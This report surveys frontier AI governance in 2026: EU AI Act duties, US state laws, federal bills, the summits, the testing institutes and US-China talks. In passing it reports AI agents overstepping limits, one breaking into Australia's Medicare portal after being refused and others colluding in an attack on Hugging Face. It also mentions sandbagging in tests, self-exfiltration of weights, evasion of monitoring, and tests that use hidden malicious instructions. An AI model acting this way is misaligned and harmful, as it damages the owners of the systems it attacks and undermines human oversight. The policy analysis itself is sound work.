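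Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Of these, the accord is least able to change the race. When a board committee delays a model, rivals gain time to catch up, and the accord doesn't require them to wait or even require that they be told of the delay.

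An earlier White House pledge offers a comparison. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and others promised the Biden administration they would test their models internally and externally and share information about risks. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes a review by MIT Technology Review a year later, which found that the companies had made progress on security, watermarks for AI output and attacking their own models to find weaknesses. They had made less progress on public reporting of what the systems could do and on ways for outsiders to report problems. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only some said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. It is hard to tell how much the companies would have done without the pledge, but they made the most progress on work they could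 do in private, which is mainly what the accord asks for.

### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft of more than 250 pages. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) attributes it to Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat. The draft would require frontier developers to undergo outside audits, publish transparency reports and report incidents. These requirements would turn much of the accord into law and add the reporting duty that it lacks. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, which would help employees like those who reportedly warned OpenAI's managers.

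In exchange, the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use AI. This appeals to developers who dislike differing state rules, but it is contentious among people who think the states have moved faster than Congress. EY's summary mentions no common alignment test, so unless a federal agency wrote one, auditors might still judge each company by its own standard.

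Other bills deal with single issues. The Remote Access Security Act would give any future order like the one against Fable 5 a stronger legal basis, but it would not by itself set the published threshold that was missing in June. The Banks–Schiff bill would let developers share warnings about threats without antitrust risk, and the bill from Casar and Sanders would ban superintelligent AI outright.

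In June, EY thought Congress was unlikely to pass any sweeping AI law in 2026. By late September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed legislation. Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and described agreement as elusive. The day before signing the accord, Amodei had given the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, so its sponsors would have to start again about four weeks before the companies' minimum standards are due.

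## Binding law in the European Union and the American states

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress has not. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of the most advanced models since August 2025. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws carry fines, unlike the White House accord.

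### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act places special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and it could do large-scale damage, for example to public health or security. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the group.

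The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts appointed by the Commission added detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the Code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can demonstrate compliance by other means. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not these duties.

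### What the code requires on loss of control

The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It includes misalignment and deception among the possible causes of loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires little for a deceptive model that is weak at hacking, biology and AI research, but the code still requires a developer to assess that model for loss of control.

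The chapter also lists tendencies that can lead to such risks, and two of them fit the 2026 incidents well. One is "lawlessness", in which a model acts without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legal interests, as the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal did. The other is collusion between AI systems, which happened in the attack on Hugging Face. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how it might arise.

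The developer then tests the model. The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. Testers must use methods that reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. The code gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate period for most tests. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI ran many tests of its own. From the results, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and can give the estimate as a label such as "moderate".

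Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. The requirement to define tiers probably explains why OpenAI has loss-of-control tiers in the framework it wrote for legal compliance but not in its Preparedness Framework. The tiers must describe capabilities, but accounting for a model's tendencies is optional. A developer could therefore define every loss-of-control tier by how well a model can evade monitoring and never set a limit on how often it tries.

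If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must stop developing, selling or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. The developer makes that judgement itself but must justify it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the day of release. The report explains why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It also contains at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples are especially useful for alignment tests, because officials can check whether an automated grader has mistaken ordinary work for sabotage.

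Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing test as added uncertainty. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and a version with minimal safeguards. It normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 working days.

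The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's own disclosure deadlines did not specify when they started. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the portal had belonged to a European government and the breach had counted as serious, the report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed anyone in Australia. But the report goes to the authorities, and the code does not require the developer to warn the owner of the hacked system.

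### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in August 2025. The list included no Chinese frontier developer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, complaining that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

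A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories for any systemic-risk model it offers in Europe, but it has to find its own way to show that it meets them.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled.

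The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act to request information from AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name its recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model.

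The break-ins by AI agents increased the pressure on developers. In mid-September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission had sent formal requests to several companies after their models acted outside permitted limits. A spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, as well as about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. METR's reassuring findings about current agents relied on the agents' reasoning being in readable text, so the companies' answers on monitoring could affect how much those findings can be trusted.

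The AI Office now has a whistleblower tool and the support of a panel of 60 independent experts, and the Commission is setting up secure environments for testing models.

By early December, the Commission was not known to have fined a frontier developer under these rules, restricted a model or completed a test of its own. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and some of these cases are complicated, but the US Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in a day. The EU has the published procedure and clear legal powers that the department lacked, but it has yet to show that it can use them quickly.

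In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other campaign groups urge EU leaders to use fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also object that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests.

### California, New York and Illinois

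Illinois adopted its law on 6 July 2026 despite strong opposition from the Trump administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law shares most of its design with the other two. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
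|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same | The same |
| What developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Largely the same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
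| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The audit is the largest difference. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature first passed a similar requirement, but that it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Illinois kept its version but postponed it by a year. Capitol News Illinois reports that legislators also clarified who could act as an auditor and how to protect confidential information, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic.

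The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture might therefore be a problem if Anthropic wanted Accenture to audit it.

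Illinois can also fine a large developer that breaks its safety framework, which gives a voluntary promise legal force once the company puts it in the framework. But the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so a change like Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause would have been legal.

The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. The EU could fine a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue up to $1.5 billion. Illinois could fine it $1 million for a first violation, which equals about ten minutes of its revenue.

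Illinois's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the EU's five days for a hacking incident, but it covers far fewer incidents. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. California's definitions are nearly identical. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach, because it injured nobody and the agent got past the portal's defences rather than OpenAI's.

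State law deals more clearly than the EU's AI Act with models that companies use only internally. Illinois requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use, including models that circumvent oversight, and by default to send the state a summary of their assessments every three months. The EU's Act centres on models that companies place on the European market. It is less clear how far it covers a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

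### Can the strictest rules become the common standard?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through global companies. If a company needs the European market, and making a separate version of its product for Europe costs more than complying everywhere, it will follow the European rules worldwide. Microsoft did something like this in 2018, when it extended the main rights in the EU's new privacy law to its customers in other countries.

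Frontier AI fits this pattern in some ways. A large training run is too expensive to repeat for each market, so a safeguard added during training reaches every customer. Developers need not repeat safety tests for each jurisdiction either. OpenAI uses one governance framework for California and the EU.

The American laws are also converging. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model emerging from their shared definitions and thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* finds that the laws cover any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use, so they apply well beyond state borders. Illinois will let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law or guidance document if one ever exists.

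As introduced in February, a separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have let a developer meet the state's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's. The bill would also have shielded such a developer from liability for catastrophic harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, and that kind of legal protection may give a company reason to welcome a strict foreign standard.

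By 2028, a large developer that followed the strictest applicable rule on each point would report serious breaches within days, let outsiders test its new models, undergo a yearly audit, and halt work on a model whose risks it judged unacceptable. Of the six parts of a common playbook, these laws cover incident reports, outside verification, penalties, and some of the required responses. They largely leave the other two, tests and thresholds, to each company. The Illinois audit, like the one in the White House accord, checks whether each developer follows its own rules.

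The EU's code might narrow this gap because it requires tests that are at least state of the art, which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond the best practice developers currently accept. If Apollo published a clearly better test for deception, a signatory that kept using an older one would have to defend its choice to the AI Office. Common tests could develop this way without a law prescribing them. Illinois similarly requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so tests from the planned standards authority could become part of their legal obligations. But neither approach will work unless regulators are willing to reject outdated tests.

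A company can also avoid some rules by leaving a market. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered regulation there too unpredictable. Leaving California would be much harder for companies with their headquarters and much of their staff there.

Other developers fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the states'. Its later models may be larger, but fines are hard to collect from a company with no offices or assets in the jurisdiction, and people can keep using an open model they have already downloaded. Developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue also avoid the states' main duties. Safe Superintelligence, which announced at its founding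 that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, could train an extremely capable model while earning far less than that.

The computing threshold will apply to more developers over time. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the states' threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. The state laws may not survive that long. If Congress passed the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in 2027, federally required audits could replace those required by Illinois before the first Illinois audit took place.

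## The summits, the safety institutes and the United Nations

European laws and US state laws apply only to developers that do business there. Since 2023, governments have sought wider agreement through a series of summits, a network of public testing institutes and the United Nations.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Later hosts gave misalignment less space on the agenda.

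| Summit | Result for frontier safety | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The declaration, and a decision to commission an international scientific report | Severe risks from the most advanced models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The companies' safety commitments, and a plan to link the new safety institutes | Safety, alongside innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | The deadline for the companies' frameworks, but no new limits | Investment, jobs and public-interest AI |
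| New Delhi, February 2026 | Promises by developers to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages | Development and access |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Still to come | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

Governments came closest to a common threshold in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out at what point a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, and to discuss proposals in time for the Paris summit. No common threshold followed. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain declined to.

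The change of subject was understandable, because a country without a frontier developer gains little from a threshold it cannot enforce and more from affordable access to AI. To attract many participants, a summit has to offer something other than thresholds. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as the two priorities for Geneva. These leave room for alignment on the agenda but don't guarantee it a place. The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025.

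### What ten institutes do together

The institutes have done more technical work than the summits. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the work well, since the members mostly try to find out why two laboratories can test the same model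 and get different results.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores out of 100 on two public tests:

| Institute | School mathematics, at first | School mathematics, after joint debugging | Reading comprehension |
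|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics gap was a technical fault caused by differences in how the institutes' software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much it let the model write. Most of the gap disappeared once the teams had compared code and logs.

The gap in reading scores couldn't be fixed the same way. The test includes questions whose answers aren't in the passage, to see whether the model invents something. The American team had the model reason step by step and gave it detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Each set-up is legitimate, but with a pass mark of 80 the model would have passed in one laboratory and failed in the other two. These tests were also easy to score because they come with reference answers, which alignment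 tests rarely have.

For the second exercise, in February 2025, members translated prompts into ten languages and used two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Having learned from the pilot, they saved time by settling their prompts and software for the hacking tests in advance. Native speakers who checked the automated grader's work disagreed with it in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

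### Grading agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, came closer to alignment because it tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models each worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent would read, or were so vague that the agent could easily send private data to the wrong person. People and two other models graded the results.

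The human and automated graders disagreed on 15 to 41 per cent of the 156 tasks, depending on the grader and the language, about whether the agent had passed. Some disagreements came from grader error. In one case, the automated graders classed an instruction to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Others were matters of judgement. The institutes had to discuss whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and whether an agent that starts on a criminal task and then stops to ask a question has failed.

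The tests contained errors. One hacking exercise referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Signs of faults in the test environment appeared in the logs of 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. A few agents also said that they were in a simulation, and at least one carried out the harmful task while advising against doing it in real life.

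The most useful warning for alignment came from the Canadian team, which graded the Farsi results. Both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English because they were worse at following Farsi instructions and using tools with Farsi text, so they often failed to complete the harm they had begun. A regulator that certified such a model on its pass rate would be rewarding it for poor Farsi skills. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

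### Why the network sets no pass mark

These results are one reason the network has no pass mark, but it has also never tried to set one. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which covers the second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes cautioned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. Seah and colleagues likewise focused more on method than on results, and identified the tested models only by letters.

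A pass mark also needs someone to enforce it. Most of the institutes are technical bodies that depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and the network has no powers of its own. The EU's AI Office is the clearest exception among the members, but its authority comes from the AI Act rather than the network. A joint pass mark would probably need the American institute's consent, and that institute is the least likely to agree because its government opposes compulsory review.

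The network's first guidance appeared in July 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes it as an aid for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full ability, keep results comparable and log what happened. Following it would have prevented the mathematics gap in the pilot, but it does not set a limit on how often an agent may deceive its user. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

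Members don't share the testing work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published records of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of them. Canada is the only other member with no such record, so national income doesn't fully explain the difference. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. The United States took no part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. The network has therefore published no joint test of the generation of agents that broke into real systems in 2026.

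### Paying for alignment research together

Better tests depend on better science, and Britain has persuaded other governments and several rival developers to help pay for it. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, as saying that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" to keep up with AI development.

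By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits when the project started. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian and Australian institutes, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences as partners.

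Shared funding avoids most of the obstacles to shared rules. OpenAI and Anthropic can both pay for research into detecting deception without agreeing on how much deception is acceptable, and developers that contributed nothing can also read the published results. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the money, which might make the fund reluctant to support work that would embarrass the company. But a board that includes independent academics advises on the project.

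The sums are small for the task. Anthropic's share sale in November raised more than 2,000 times as much as the whole fund. In February the government announced a second round, but the UK AI Security Institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026. Adan and colleagues argue that short-term project money suits single studies better than the permanent teams needed to test each new model. It is probably also less suited to alignment research that takes years.

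### What scientists agree on

The report commissioned at Bletchley has become the main international summary of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that testing before release had become harder, partly because more models could recognise when they were being tested.

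The International AI Safety Report found companies' practices more developed than a year earlier but uneven and mostly voluntary, with little evidence of how well many safeguards work outside the laboratory. The report is useful to governments because experts nominated by some 30 countries oversaw it, which makes it hard to dismiss as a company's marketing or a campaign's alarmism. It leaves the choice of policy to governments.

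An annual report also goes out of date before the next one appears. Three months after this one was published, METR judged that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and five months after publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In late 2025, Bengio's team had already begun to issue shorter updates between editions.

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers met in Singapore to decide what to study next. They included staff of American developers and members of leading Chinese institutions. Their Singapore Consensus doesn't put its priorities in order of importance, but sorts them into three areas:

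- Assessment: how to measure what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm, including through loss of control.
- Development: how to specify what people want from a system, build it to do that, and check the result. Most alignment research belongs here.
- Control: how to monitor a system in use and intervene when it misbehaves, including a system that resists correction.

The Singapore group also looked for work that rivals would want to share because it gives none of them an advantage, such as methods of verification. If American and Chinese researchers both trusted a way to check how a data centre was being used, either government could propose a limit without relying on the other's assurance that it was complying. However, scientists reach agreement much more easily than their governments do, and the Consensus doesn't bind the scientists or the governments.

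### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, both confined to non-military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise evidence without recommending policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the forum where governments discuss such evidence.

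The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written by Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, reports that 170 countries took part and that the panel presented its first assessment there. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the Dialogue's work on safety, want new systems tested independently against agreed thresholds before release, safety protocols published and incidents reported. Their proposal contains most of a common playbook, but the countries present did not adopt it.

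Their immediate requests are more modest. The panel's findings have no formal route into the governments' discussions, and Finlay wants that route created before the next session in May 2027. She also proposes a fund to help poorer countries attend and a common safety baseline drawn from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments and the technical standards that engineers already use. A baseline would help countries that are writing their first AI law, but the Seoul commitments set no common threshold, so a baseline built from them would lack one too.

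The Security Council has more power than either body because it can adopt resolutions that bind every member state. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed it on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. A briefing creates no obligations, and both the United States and China can veto a resolution. A year earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

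### Two ideas for a world organisation

China supports a larger international role, on its own terms. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China as still building it up a year later. China presents the organisation mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries, which appeals to governments that the American developers' plans leave out. No proposal for common alignment tests has become public. American membership is also hard to imagine, so the organisation might set rules for China's own frontier developers and for countries that have none.

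Others want a new agency with safety as its purpose. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, had already suggested a way to create such an agency in *Elders urge global co-operation to manage risks and share benefits of AI*. One or more countries would ask the UN's International Law Commission, through the General Assembly, to draft a treaty. Another campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system may cross. In early December, governments were not close to such an agreement.

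Even an AI agency with wide support would take time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the resulting agency began work in 1957. Its inspectors can also weigh and count nuclear material, whereas the institutes' exercises show how hard it is to agree on one number for an AI model's behaviour. An AI agency could begin with incident reports, which don't need such a number.

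Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress might become politically feasible only after a crisis. The attack on Hugging Face was a modest test of that idea. It helped bring about a White House accord, and the Medicare breach led to plans for an Australian law, but neither produced a global agreement. Perhaps the crisis was too small, since nobody died and most people never noticed. The best argument for having a draft agreement ready is that it would be reckless to wait for a larger crisis.

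### Could middle powers use their markets?

In the commentary that PYMNTS summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members act without waiting for Washington and Beijing. These countries would let developers sell in their combined markets only if the developers met common safety requirements, including compulsory tests before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and bring a joint agenda to Geneva in June.

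The combined market is big enough to matter, since these economies together produced roughly $34 trillion in 2025, slightly more than the United States. On revenue alone, a developer would clearly do better to comply than to leave. Suppose it earns $50 billion a year, $10 billion of it from the coalition. Leaving would cost it $10 billion a year. A 30-day test that delayed a new model in those countries would put at most about $0.8 billion at risk, and probably much less, because customers would keep paying for the old model. Even if the coalition made the developer delay the model worldwide, it would lose at most about $4.1 billion in sales.

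However, a developer in a race may value a month's lead far more than a month's sales. If the coalition asked only for a test before local release, the developer could launch in the United States first and keep its lead while companies in coalition countries waited. The delay would also weaken cyber defences in those countries, because a model that is good at hacking can also find weaknesses to repair, and attackers elsewhere might have it before a hospital in Seoul or São Paulo did. Giving security teams early access would reduce that problem.

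Each member would also be tempted to leave. If India admitted a new model immediately while Japan and the EU insisted on an audit first, Indian firms would gain a head start. Washington could encourage such defections with trade threats, or deny members access, as it did to every foreigner when it restricted Fable 5. The middle powers hold at most about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, so they have no good substitute for that access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that none of them can match the United States or China, and that their joint efforts should remain modest and aim to preserve some choice and bargaining power.

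Some critics think middle powers should not make global safety rules their goal. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges safety advocates to work on those countries' national interests instead. A forum discussion of his argument, *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, adds that advocates lose influence when they ask a country to sacrifice its interests for the common good. It also notes that harm from misuse may appear first in middle powers. The coalition can reduce the conflict between national interests and global safety by choosing tests that serve both. For example, Australia and every other country with government websites have a clear interest in knowing whether an agent will break into one after being refused access.

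Market access gives leverage only at the point of sale, which is a more serious limit for alignment. That leverage would not extend to a model that a company keeps for its own research, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, or to an open model that people have already downloaded. Withholding chipmaking supplies would reach further because it would also affect training. The research group Forethought considers a bargain in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in return for continued access to frontier AI. South Korean memory chips and Dutch chipmaking machines are hard to replace. But suppliers would lose their best customers if they cut them off, so the threat is better suited to a dispute about survival than to one about audits.

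A coalition would also need people who can run the tests. Japan, South Korea, France and the EU already belong to the institutes' network, while India, Brazil and South Africa do not. The easiest way to start would be to build on the European system. The AI Act lets the Commission remove a model from the market, and the voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to a safety report and, with some exceptions, outside evaluation. Japan or Brazil could require the same report and accept the same evaluators. The developer would then face one test instead of six, and the Commission would be under more pressure to use its powers because other countries would rely on its judgement.

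## The talks between the United States and China

A coalition of middle powers could not bind the United States or China. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no agreement, and no second round followed before President Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement has no means of enforcement, and it covers only the decision itself, so an AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles to the person deciding would not breach it.

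### The agreements of 2026

Trade negotiators held a first session on AI during consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which relays a statement by China's commerce ministry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. Xi's state visit followed, and on 25 and 26 September each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which nearly match. In both, the governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

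The White House added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese text still uses the term "AI". The name hardly matters, but the episode is a reason to be cautious when only one government reports an agreement.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous agents. That suggestion is the closest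 either government has come to putting misalignment on the agenda.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The American broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, without mentioning the military.

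| Point | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| People control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Written | Written | Both governments' word |
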